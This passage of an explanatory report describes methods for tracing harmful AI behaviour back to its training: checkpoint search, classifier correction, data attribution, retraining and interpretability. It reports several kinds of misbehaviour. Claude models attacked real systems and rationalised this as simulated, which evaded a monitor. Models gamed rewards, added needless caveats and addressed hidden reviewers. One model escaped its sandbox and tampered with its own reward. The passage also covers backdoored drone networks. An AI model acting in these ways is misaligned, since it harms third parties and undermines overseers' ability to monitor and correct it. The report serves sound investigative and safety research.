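Both returns fall by 2, and the short aisle's return is still 0.9 higher. The bonus of 1.6 for entering the short aisle doesn't change which route is best, though an investigator who found it in the code might blame it for the robot's choice. The bonus could still affect how quickly the robot learns, which matters if training stopped early.

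Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also showed that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, may alter that policy unless one assumes more about the environment. An agent gains no extra reward from potential-based shaping by going in circles, because the shaping terms cancel there too. According to Google DeepMind (2020), the points for targets in the boat race were not potential-based, so they changed the optimal policy from finishing to circling.

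Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains unknown even with unlimited data and a correct rule for how the agent acts:

| Available evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including how much worse the others are |
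| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Trajectories from a Boltzmann-rational policy | The same, plus the reward for anything unreachable |
| The exact return of every possible run from the start | Shaping with a potential of 0 at the start, plus the reward for anything unreachable |

The last row suggests that investigators should look for old training logs even if the reward code is gone, because recorded returns reveal more about the reward than behaviour alone does.

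How reward is divided among outcomes matters when conditions change. Suppose driving on leads to a clear aisle 90% of the time and a blocked one 10% of the time. A reward of 1 for the clear aisle and −9 for the blocked one averages 0, and so does a reward of 0 for both. You can't tell from the agent's behaviour which one it was trained on. But in a warehouse where the aisle is blocked half the time, the first reward averages −4 and the second still averages 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcomes have different probabilities in a new environment, a reward function that fits all the old behaviour can give that action any average reward there.

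In the warehouse simulator, collisions never happened. The robot's training behaviour is therefore compatible with a penalty of 50 for hitting somebody, a penalty of 5,000 or no penalty. Investigators could not use inverse reinforcement learning to determine whether the designers had forgotten the penalty. Skalse and colleagues suggest that observing behaviour in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. But a trained policy may act erratically in an unfamiliar environment, and the method's assumption about how behaviour follows from reward would then be wrong.

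The rule can also be wrong about the original behaviour. If the robot hits people because it never learned to slow down, a method that assumes it acts optimally will infer a reward that favours hitting people. That inferred reward would describe the robot's behaviour without revealing anything about the reward it received.

### The reward given and the goal learned

Investigators cannot tell what an agent learned to pursue even from the complete reward code, because several goals may earn the same reward in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin learned to head for the end of the level. A faulty reward does not rule out the agent also learning the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the agent can then generalise it badly as well.

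The behaviour may also have begun before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* reports that language models can pick up reward hacking in supervised fine-tuning, where they learn from example answers, even if only about 1% of the examples contain it. Even if the reward favours a hack, investigators should test the model from before reinforcement learning to see whether it already used that hack.

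Rewarding only correct results does not always prevent a model from learning to cheat. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* reports that a model became more inclined to cheat on tests after training on a small set of coding answers, even though the answers that cheated had been filtered out. About 32% of the reasoning traces included a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% included a statement that a test case was incorrect. The remaining answers were acceptable, but the training may also have reinforced the reasoning that led to them.

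The boat agent was rewarded only for points. It may have learned to seek them, to hit those three targets, or just to keep turning in that part of the lagoon. All three behaviours would have earned the same score. Investigators could move the targets elsewhere on the course and run the agent again. If it kept circling in the empty lagoon, it had probably not learned to seek points.

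## Tracing the behaviour back through training

A reward can only strengthen behaviour that the agent has already tried. The warehouse simulator rewarded the robot from the first day of training for keeping its speed as it approached people, but the robot still had to do this and be rewarded for it repeatedly before it became a habit. If investigators can find out when the habit formed, they can check what the robot was experiencing then and which versions of the simulator and reward code the developers were using.

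### How an accident becomes a habit

Self-learning creates a second difficulty for investigators, besides the loss of overwritten policies, because each policy generates the experience that trains the next one. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a circular dependency between data and model.

Suppose the robot at first slows down near people in 100 of every 1,000 runs. In an early batch, many of those slow runs happen to end at a blocked packing station and earn no reward, so training cuts the share to 10 in 1,000. The robot now collects a tenth as much experience of slowing down, so training needs about ten times as long to correct the false association between slowing down and the blocked station. Meanwhile, the other 990 runs keep earning rewards at full speed, and they may push the share to zero before the association is corrected.

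No single run caused this habit. The runs with the blocked station started it, but the robot never drove fast at a person in those runs. It did so in the later fast runs, though removing any one of them would leave thousands of others. Investigators can still try to find out when the habit appeared, which groups of runs contributed most, and whether it would have formed without them.

### Searching the checkpoints

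Suppose the developers saved 64 checkpoints, and the last one, which was controlling the robot, does not slow the robot down when it approaches people. If the habit appeared once and stayed, investigators can find the first checkpoint that has it in six tests. They start with checkpoint 32. If that checkpoint has the habit, the habit began somewhere in checkpoints 1 to 32, and otherwise in 33 to 64. Each further test halves the remaining range, so the sixth leaves one checkpoint.

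If checkpoint 1 already has the habit, it may come from the starting model. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of how reward hacking develops, avoided this problem by using models released in late 2024, before reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers became standard. Earlier exposure to such training could have masked the hacking or changed how it developed. Accident investigators have to work with the model that was involved, so they can't avoid the problem this way.

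The tests are cheap if the behaviour is common, because a few trials with a dummy in the aisle are enough. Rare behaviour takes far more work. To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂, investigators need about this many rollouts of each checkpoint:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 1% and 3%, n is about 765. Six tests and one reference checkpoint then need 5,355 rollouts. At ten minutes each, these take almost 900 hours of running time, though many can run in parallel.

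Even this many rollouts may be too few, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half of the checkpoints. Suppose three of the six tested checkpoints have the behaviour. The chance of a correct result is 80% for each of those three and 97.5% for each of the other three, since only half of the 5% risk is in the direction of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the probability that all six results are correct is 0.8³ × 0.975³, or about 47%. Reducing the 5% risk to 1% and raising the 80% chance to 99% would increase this probability to about 96%, but would take about 2,340 rollouts per checkpoint.

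Investigators can often save work by starting each rollout just before the decision. If the robot misbehaves in 1% of runs only because it rarely meets anyone, they can put a person in every run.

The search also assumes a sudden and permanent change. If the rate rises by one percentage point per checkpoint, from 1% at the first to 64% at the last, a search for the first checkpoint above 4% returns checkpoint 5, and a search with a 49% threshold returns checkpoint 50. The robot learned the habit gradually, so neither checkpoint marks the moment it did so. A plot of the rate over training would describe what happened better.

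A binary search for the onset of a habit can give the wrong checkpoint if the habit disappears and later returns. Suppose the habit appears at checkpoint 10, disappears after checkpoint 20 and returns at checkpoint 50. The search tests checkpoints 32, 48, 56, 52, 50 and 49, and gives 50 as the onset because it tests no checkpoint from the first episode. Testing every eighth checkpoint first would reveal the habit at checkpoint 16, but could still miss a short episode between two tested checkpoints.

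If the developers deleted most of the checkpoints, investigators can only tell that the behaviour began somewhere between two surviving ones. If those are 100 updates apart and each update used 512 rollouts, that interval contains 51,200 rollouts.

### Grading stored rollouts

If the developers kept the training rollouts, investigators can look for the behaviour in those instead of rerunning old checkpoints. They write a description of the behaviour, have a classifier (usually a language model) grade a sample of rollouts from each stage of training, and plot the share flagged at each stage. This works even if the checkpoints are gone. It also shows the behaviour in the situations that trained the agent, along with the reward the agent received in them.

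Anthropic used both stored rollouts and checkpoints to investigate four incidents in which its Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified its actions. The company tried to find where in training this reasoning had come from.

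For the checkpoint tests, Anthropic ran 12 simulated scenarios five times each, or 60 rollouts per checkpoint, and had a model score the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average for Claude Opus 5, a newer model, fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 late in it. Mythos 5 went from about 5.2 midway through to 4.1 at the end. A classifier also searched stored training episodes for cases in which the model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then broke it:

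| Model | Flagged early | Flagged midway | Flagged late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Opus 5 improved greatly in the checkpoint tests, but the rate of the behaviour in training hardly changed. The two methods may have measured different things, since the training episodes contained only mild forms of the behaviour. Anthropic also warns that the mix of training tasks changed, which makes models hard to compare. Similarly, if developers add tasks that invite rule-breaking halfway through a run, the share of flagged episodes can rise without any change in the policy.

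A narrower search found behaviour closer to that in the incident. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive actions by saying that its surroundings were simulated. A random sample of 1,000 episodes would have a 22% chance of including at least one such case. The cases were concentrated in certain computer-use tasks, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. In these tasks, the rate fell from about 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in it.

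Because the rates did not rise, Anthropic concluded that training did not consistently encourage biased reasoning, and it found no single root cause. But the overall rate can fall even if one faulty task rewards the behaviour, because hundreds of others may discourage it. Investigators can check for such a task by comparing the rewards of flagged and unflagged rollouts of the same task.

### When the classifier distorts the trend

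The share that a classifier flags depends on its errors as well as on the behaviour:

flagged share = d × p + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the true rate, d is the share of real cases the classifier detects, and f is the share of harmless rollouts it flags by mistake. The following made-up cases show how the trend can go wrong:

| What happens during training | Flagged early | Flagged late |
|---|---|---|
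| The true rate rises from 1% to 3%, with d = 90% and f = 2% throughout | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| The true rate stays at 1%, but f rises from 1% to 3%, with d = 90% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| The true rate rises from 1% to 3%, but d falls from 90% to 30%, with f = 0 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

In the first case, a threefold increase looks much smaller. In the second, the classifier might make more errors on longer or stranger answers, which would show a trend even if the behaviour hadn't changed. In the third, the behaviour becomes three times as common but the curve stays flat.

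The third case could arise if a model learns to describe its actions more innocently. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the chain of thought led it to treat everything as simulated. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50%. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also reports that Anthropic accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of training runs, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

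Investigators can correct the curve if they know the classifier's detection rate d and false-positive rate f, since the true share is p = (flagged share − f) / (d − f). To estimate d and f, they need some rollouts labelled by hand, including ones the classifier did not flag. They should do this separately for early, middle and late training, because the error rates may change. The people labelling can also make mistakes. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer.

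### Signs of a fault in the training process

Investigators can also look for the moment when training itself went wrong. One useful measure is the policy's entropy, which shows how evenly it spreads its choices:

H = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

With four equally likely actions, the entropy H is 1.39. If one action has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, H is 0.17. Entropy normally falls as an agent learns, but a sudden early drop can mean that the agent has settled on one tactic before trying the alternatives. The reward may not reveal this, because the chosen tactic can keep earning the same amount.

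*Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn to attack a simulated computer network. Such agents may repeat actions that add to the reward without advancing the attack. The researchers tracked entropy, the dominance of single actions and errors in value estimates during training. They report that problems showed up in these signals well before they showed up in aggregate performance figures. They also found that, in large networks, the common technique of replaying surprising experiences more often could make learning worse without a clear sign in the overall scores.

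Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, built a tool that watches for symptoms like these and suggests causes:

| Symptom during training | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| A sharp drop in entropy | The agent has stopped exploring and considers only immediate reward |
| Strong fluctuations in entropy | The learning rate is too high |
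| The same actions over and over | The agent is stuck with a mediocre solution |
| Runs that end too soon | The limit on steps per run is too low |
| Invalid numbers from the environment | A mistake in the environment's design |

The tool correctly diagnosed 83% of cases in a test on 11 faulty programs from the programming forum Stack Overflow. In a separate study with 15 practitioners, those who used it found 3.6 times as many faults as those who debugged by hand. Both tests were small and involved programs that did not train properly, whereas an agent that causes an accident may have trained well. The warehouse robot, for example, learned to deliver boxes quickly in a simulator with unrealistic workers, and its entropy and reward may both have looked normal.

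The timing of a symptom can still support another finding. If the checkpoint search shows that the behaviour began just after a sharp fall in entropy, poor exploration becomes a plausible explanation. Investigators would then check the stored rollouts to see how often the robot was still slowing down for people at that point.

### Data attribution

A checkpoint search may leave tens of thousands of rollouts as possible sources of the habit. Data attribution tries to rank them by how much each contributed. *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh and colleagues, 2023) presented an early version for reinforcement learning. According to Goel and colleagues, it represents whole trajectories as lists of numbers and uses these to link an agent's decisions to influential training trajectories.

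Hu and colleagues developed a method for agents that generate their own data as they learn. It applies to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that alternates between collecting a batch of experience and updating the policy in small steps. A record is one decision from the batch, with its situation, action, reward and advantage estimate, which is the algorithm's guess at how much better the action was than the policy's average. The method scores each record by how far training on it pushed the policy towards a chosen behaviour:

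Iᵢ = Σⱼ ∇f(θⱼ) · ∇L(θⱼ, zᵢ)

The weights at update j are θⱼ, the record is zᵢ, and L is the objective that PPO maximises. The function f measures the behaviour under investigation, for example the log-probability that the robot keeps its speed as it approaches a person. Each gradient (∇) gives the direction of change in the weights that increases L or f fastest. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the score is positive, and training on the record made the behaviour more likely.

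In a policy with only two weights, the gradient of f might be (2, −1), and a record from an empty aisle might have the gradient (0.5, 0.1). The record's score is then 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.1, or 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.01, training on it once raises the log probability by about 0.009, which makes the behaviour about 0.9% more likely. A record with the gradient (−0.2, 0.4) scores −0.8, so training on it makes the behaviour less likely.

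In one experiment, Hu and colleagues traced how a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. At first, the most influential records were ones where slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, almost regardless of the situation. Later, they came from similar situations, with a vehicle close ahead. Near the end of training, most influence scores were close to zero and were mainly noise. Investigators who analysed only the last batch before deployment could therefore miss the experience that formed the behaviour. To use the method well, they need to know roughly when the behaviour formed.

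The researchers also looked for records that harmed learning, and found that many had misleading advantage estimates. In a navigation game, for example, the algorithm rated a move as better than average even though it took the agent away from its goal. Removing harmful records during training reduced the training rounds needed to match ordinary PPO by 20–67% across six environments. When the researchers trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to produce less toxic text, removing harmful records cut the rounds needed by more than half.

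However, these scores cover only one round of collecting and learning, so they leave out a record's effect on the experience that later policies collect. That effect is how the blocked station turned into a habit. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so investigators cannot tell from a high score what would have happened without the record.

### Following a record through later rounds

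Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, start from the counterfactual instead. They define a record's effect as the difference its removal from one update would make after all the remaining training:

effect(z) = f(final weights without z) − f(final weights with z)

Computing this exactly would require a new training run for each record, so they estimate it. They calculate the small change in the weights from leaving out the record, then carry this change forward through every later update:

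Δⱼ = AⱼΔⱼ₋₁ + BⱼΔ₀

In a later training round, Δ₀ is the difference in the weights at the start, when the policy collects its experience, and Δⱼ is the difference after update j. Aⱼ describes how the update carries an existing difference forward, and Bⱼ describes how a different policy would have collected different experience.

Measuring a record's effect over several rounds can reverse the result from a single round. When Liu and colleagues trained an agent to land a spacecraft, some records looked harmful within their own round but proved helpful over several. The one-round scores also tended to be too high for experience from late in an episode.

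To test their estimates, Liu and colleagues removed groups of records, retrained the agents over two rounds with fresh experience, and compared the ranking of the actual effects with the predicted one. A rank correlation of 1 would be a perfect match:

| Method | Simulated ant robot | Simulated running robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn, the method behind the one-round scores | 0.06 | 0.14 |
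| RL-IF without the effect on later experience | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Full RL-IF | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF does better than the alternatives, but a correlation of about 0.2 is weak. The predicted ranking accounts for only about 4–5% of the variation in the actual one, which is not nearly enough to blame an accident on a particular record. It can be enough to improve training, which benefits even if filtering removes only somewhat more harmful records than useful ones. Filtering with RL-IF reduced the number of rollouts needed to match ordinary training by 42.8% on average, and it also worked on GPT-Neo.

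The effect on later experience seemed to make almost no difference, but the test covered only two rounds. Suppose each round has one update with A = 0.9 and B = 0.05. After two rounds, 90% of the original difference remains (0.95²), compared with 81% if B is ignored. After 20 rounds, the figures are 36% and 12%, so ignoring B would understate the record's effect by a factor of about three. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap grows much more slowly under certain conditions, including a learning rate that shrinks from round to round, but they say that the effect need not be small in general.

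### Attribution in language models

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution on a language model with a planted behaviour, so that its source in training was known. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Nautiyal ranked the training steps by the size of their gradients, without using information about the planted behaviour. This ranking did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance, and it matched or beat the best method that targeted the behaviour in two of three training runs.

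A large update tends to change many things in a model at once, so it often looks relevant to whatever behaviour investigators are examining. They should therefore compare any attribution result with a ranking of the updates by size alone. Nautiyal also found that, once the model had fully learned the behaviour, the fluency of its text predicted the behaviour at least as well as any of the gradient methods. When fluency was controlled for, the results for individual rollouts varied between training runs and even between sets of generated texts.

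Attributing a behaviour to groups of prompts may be more realistic than attributing it to single rollouts. *SimHack* (2026) models how reinforcing a hack on one training prompt changes the probability of hacking on others, and uses this to find prompts from which hacking could spread. Developers also use attribution for tasks that require less precision about causes. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses it to filter out answers that earned a reward for their outcome but whose reasoning may be unsound.

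### Retraining without the suspect experience

Investigators can test a suspected source directly by training again without it:

1. Go back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, and restore the optimiser's state and the original environments and settings.
2. Remove the suspect experience, such as all runs in one faulty environment, and train past the original onset.
3. Train again from the same checkpoint with nothing removed.
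4. Repeat both with several random seeds, and compare how often the behaviour appears.

Retraining without the suspect experience gives stronger evidence than an attribution score, because investigators observe the effect of removing it instead of estimating that effect from gradients. Retraining runs with nothing removed are as essential as the unchanged runs in counterfactual replay, since the habit may not form a second time even with the same experience. Removing a random selection of the same size is another useful control, because any large removal can disturb training.

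Suppose the habit appears in all three unchanged runs and in none of the three runs without the suspect environment. If removing the environment had no effect, this split would occur by chance one time in 20. With five runs of each kind, the chance would be one in 252.

Hu and colleagues rule out retraining as a general attribution method because it takes too much computation. It takes less if a checkpoint search has already narrowed down when the behaviour began. If the behaviour appeared at checkpoint 50 of 64, six runs from checkpoint 49 to checkpoint 52 would cover 18 checkpoint intervals in total, or about 28% of the original training computation. Six complete runs would take six times the original computation. However, the shorter runs could not reveal a cause from before checkpoint 49.

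Investigators also have to decide where the remaining experience comes from. If they reuse the stored rollouts, they measure only the direct effect of the removed ones, and the new policy learns from decisions it might never have made. If the new policy collects its own experience, they also measure how the removal affects later data. This is closer to what would have happened without the removed rollouts, but the results vary more.

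Anthropic used a similar method to search for the source of biased reasoning, but added experience rather than removing it. It trained a new branch from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, with more environments designed to teach appropriate boundaries. Some of these environments contain deliberately impossible tasks and reward the model only if it accepts failure. The average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 in the new branch, compared with 4.1 in the finished Mythos 5.

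This supports the view that a lack of such training contributed to the problem. Anthropic had earlier trained a version of Mythos 5 with a few environments of this kind, but released a version without them, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic's tests had shown only a small decline in alignment, within the normal variation between training runs. The company now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. But the later experiment compares only one finished model with one new branch, so some of the difference between 2.8 and 4.1 could also be normal variation between runs.

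### Adding the suspect experience

Investigators can also run the reverse experiment, deliberately training a model in the environments they suspect caused the behaviour. Anthropic trained a Claude model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. The resulting model strongly pursued high scores, even when that meant causing harm. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The model did not misbehave to the same degree before this training.

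Later tests included a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. A Claude Opus 4.8 variant trained to exploit rewards carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models ever did. Together with the comparison before and after training, this result is good evidence that reward hacking can lead to much wider misbehaviour. The environments in these experiments did not teach the model to attack Hugging Face specifically, so investigators who searched the training data only for similar attacks might overlook the source of the behaviour.

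Adding an experience to training can show that it is able to produce a behaviour, but testing whether the behaviour would have appeared anyway requires removing that experience. Anthropic's experiment therefore does not establish that reward hacking caused any particular incident. The company says it does not consider cheating in training the only cause of its own incidents or of those at other companies.

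### Rolling back three days of training

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that did not mention a reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty.

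The notes gave a clue to their source, because some training environments did mention a reviewer in the prompt. Anthropic concluded that the model had carried the habit over from those environments to other tasks. The company went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned these behaviours, changed the environments and resumed training.

This is a sensible repair, but it is weaker evidence about the cause than a controlled retraining test. If the notes did not return, the changes to the environments might have prevented them, or the model might have had different experience the second time. To find out which, Anthropic would also have had to resume training from the same checkpoint with the old environments.

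In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the underlying software. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and returned them to training only after fixing them. To run a retraining test on any model from before the freeze, investigators would need the old versions of the environments with their faults intact.

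## Looking inside an opaque policy

Retraining may confirm that the flawed simulator caused the warehouse robot's habit, but it does not show exactly what the habit is. The robot does not slow down as it approaches people, and it may be responding to their movement, their clothing or something nobody has thought of. Investigators need to know which, because that determines who else is at risk from the same policy.

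### What opacity means

Policy opacity is different from secrecy, because it remains even if investigators have every weight and can calculate every output. Different internal computations can produce identical behaviour in every situation on record and diverge only in new ones. For two policies π₁ and π₂ and a set D of recorded situations:

π₁(a|s) = π₂(a|s) for every s in D, but π₁(a|s) ≠ π₂(a|s) for some s outside D

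Suppose everyone in the training simulator was moving and wore an orange vest, while all the boxes stood still and were grey. The robot could have learned to keep its speed towards anything that moves, or towards anything orange:

| Obstacle ahead | Rule based on movement | Rule based on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Moving worker in orange | Keeps speed | Keeps speed |
| Stationary grey box | Slows down | Slows down |
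| Stationary worker in orange | Slows down | Keeps speed |
| Moving worker in grey | Keeps speed | Slows down |

Only the cases in the first two rows occurred in training, so an investigator cannot tell the rules apart even with a complete set of training rollouts. The accident log does not help either if the injured worker was walking and wore orange. If the operator guessed that colour was the problem and bought grey vests, a robot that follows the movement rule would keep hitting people.

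### Changing one feature at a time

Investigators need only black-box access to test these two rules. They recreate the incident, change one feature and see whether the action changes with it. Suppose the robot keeps its speed towards a moving dummy in 19 of 20 trials with the dummy in orange and 19 of 20 with it in grey, but slows down in 18 of 20 when the dummy stands still. The robot's choice to slow down then depends on whether the dummy is moving and hardly at all on its colour. Unlike counterfactual replay, this test changes the situation rather than the action.

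The test can mislead if two features work together. A robot might slow down for everything except objects that are both moving and orange. Changing either feature would make it slow down, so investigators who tested only colour would find only half the rule. Testing every combination works for two features, but ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations. Investigators therefore have to choose likely candidates, and they can easily leave out the one that matters.

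They also need to know how easily irrelevant changes to the input alter the policy's action. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a way to find directions in which small input changes, including some too slight for people to notice, can alter a policy's decisions. In tests on Atari games, agents trained to be robust had different unstable directions from ordinary agents, and the robust agents' directions varied much more over time. Investigators should therefore include some changes that ought not to matter, such as a slightly different shadow on the floor. If these alter the robot's action as often as a new vest does, the vest is probably not the explanation.

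### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) describes the best-known case of goal misgeneralisation. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

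The agent's skill carried over to the new levels, so incompetence does not explain the result. The reward function was also correct. In the return test, running to the end would score as well as seeking the coin in the training levels but worse in the new ones, which suggests that the failure came from a training environment that did not distinguish the two behaviours.

Langosco and colleagues then retrained the agent with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. These results support the diagnosis, because changing the coin's position in training also changed the learned goal.

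The coin had some influence on the original agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to estimate how often an agent that ignored it would miss it. The original agent missed the visible coin less often than this, even when the coin had never been moved during training.

"Reaching the end" could also mean either going to the wall or simply going right. To find out which the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and carried on through it every time. If its true stopping rate were 2.6% or more, the chance of seeing no stops in 114 cases would be at most 5%.

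The agent's value estimates, by contrast, were highest just before the wall and fell once the agent had gone through it. In 950 images from different parts of the levels, the presence of the coin had no discernible effect on these estimates. An investigator who relied on the value function would have concluded that the policy was trying to reach the wall. The policy and the value function had learned different things, even though they shared most of their network.

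In another experiment, which resembles the question about the vests, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training had not favoured colour over shape, so the designers could not have predicted this preference from the reward.

These tests are convincing partly because the agent is obviously still competent. For less obvious cases, Langosco and colleagues propose comparing whether a trajectory is better explained by a mixture of agents pursuing various goals or by a mixture of simple policies that react to their surroundings without a goal. In a small grid world, this method gave agents heading for the goal's old location a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and agents that had lost their way about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments,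 and it requires a list of possible goals and their probabilities.

### Simplified copies of a policy

Contrast tests require investigators to guess which features matter. They may get some ideas by training a simpler model to imitate the policy. A decision tree, for example, is a flowchart of questions such as "Is the obstacle less than 3 metres away?", which lead to an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, describe a method called VIPER for extracting such a tree:

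1. Run the original policy and record the situations and its actions.
2. Train a tree to choose the same actions, with more weight on situations where a wrong choice would cost more reward.
3. Run the tree, and record what the original policy would do in the situations the tree gets into.
4. Add these examples to the data and train a new tree.
5. Repeat, and keep the tree that performs best.

Step 3 is necessary because a small mistake by the tree can lead to situations that the original policy never enters. The weight in step 2 is the value of the situation minus that of the worst available action, v(s) − min q(s,a). This weighting makes the trees much smaller. For the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes to match the neural network's perfect score, compared with 7,967 for a method without the weighting.

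An accident investigator might want different weights. In the warehouse simulator, the return was 7.29 for keeping speed near a worker and 6.56 for slowing down, a difference of 0.73. The returns for the short aisle and the long way round differed by 2.51, so VIPER would give more than three times as much weight to the choice of aisle as to the choice that endangered the worker.

A tree can also have faults that the policy does not. For a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly, as the network had done in 50 games. They then used an automated prover to check every possible starting position, and it found one from which the tree could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. The network did not fail in that case. In an accident investigation, the tree would have clearly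 explained something the network did not do.

The usual measure of such a copy is its fidelity, the share of situations in which it chooses the same action as the original. Ordinary situations dominate this average. A copy that agrees with the robot in 99% of 100,000 recorded situations disagrees in 1,000, and those could include all 200 in which a person was close in front of the robot. Incidents tend to happen in unusual situations, where the copy has had few examples to learn from.

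Fidelity does not guarantee good performance either. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a copy that matched an agent's actions 82.9% of the time in the game MsPacman but scored poorly. In RoadRunner, a copy with a fidelity of only 54.7% scored better than the original. Some records are too uniform to copy from. *ReShap* (2026) reports failing to fit one type of copy to an agent in these two games because the agent's recorded rollouts contained fewer than two distinct actions. Such records cannot show what would make the agent act differently.

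Copying a policy with continuous actions, such as steering or force, can introduce behaviour that the original lacks. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree copied from a network kept a pole balanced by switching rapidly between fixed levels of force, while the original network adjusted the force smoothly. If vibration had damaged a motor, investigators who studied only the tree would have wrongly blamed the original policy.

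Large trees are also hard to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always list the rules that led a VIPER tree to an action, but people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 9,757 nodes to imitate a simulated running robot.

Investigators can reduce these problems by training the copy on situations close to the incident and measuring its fidelity there. They should then test any extracted rule against the original policy. *ORCAID* (2026), a method for extracting rules from policies with continuous actions, includes such a test. The researchers mirrored the extracted rules, for example from left to right, and made the original policy follow them. Where this improved the results, they had found a weakness in the policy itself.

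### Activations as clues

With grey-box access, investigators can also watch what happens inside the system as it runs. Schneider and Breitinger imagined a drone that films football matches and follows the referee. An attacker has retrained its vision network to also recognise one player's shirt number, so that the drone can drop on that player. The investigators can read the values in the drone's memory but do not know how the network is laid out.

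Investigators feed the drone's network footage similar to what it received at the match and record its activations, the numbers the network computes from each image. They then sort the memory cells into 500 groups, each made up of cells that respond alike, and look at the six images that produce the strongest response in each group. If all six images for a group show the number 10, the network has probably learned to recognise that number.

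To test the method, Schneider and Breitinger measured how many of the top images for each group showed a suspicious number. These are the averages for the network's top layers:

| The network's normal task | Tampered network | Untampered network |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the referee from everyone else | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Tell several shirt numbers apart | 1.3% | 0.4% |

In the first case, the normal task does not require shirt numbers, so any group that responds to them is suspicious. In the second, an untampered network also responds to shirt numbers, so investigators need one for comparison and may have to train it themselves.

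A second case shows why ordinary tests may not reveal tampering. A delivery drone should drop parcels on a landing pad, and the attacker wants it to drop one on a person. Schneider and Breitinger simulated this with a standard set of images. When the attacker replaced the landing pads in the training data with pictures of the person, the network misclassified 99% of the pads, compared with 40% for an untampered network. When the attacker added the person and kept the pads, the error rate was 42%, so the network looked normal. The researchers had to examine its activations to separate the attacker's targets from legitimate ones.

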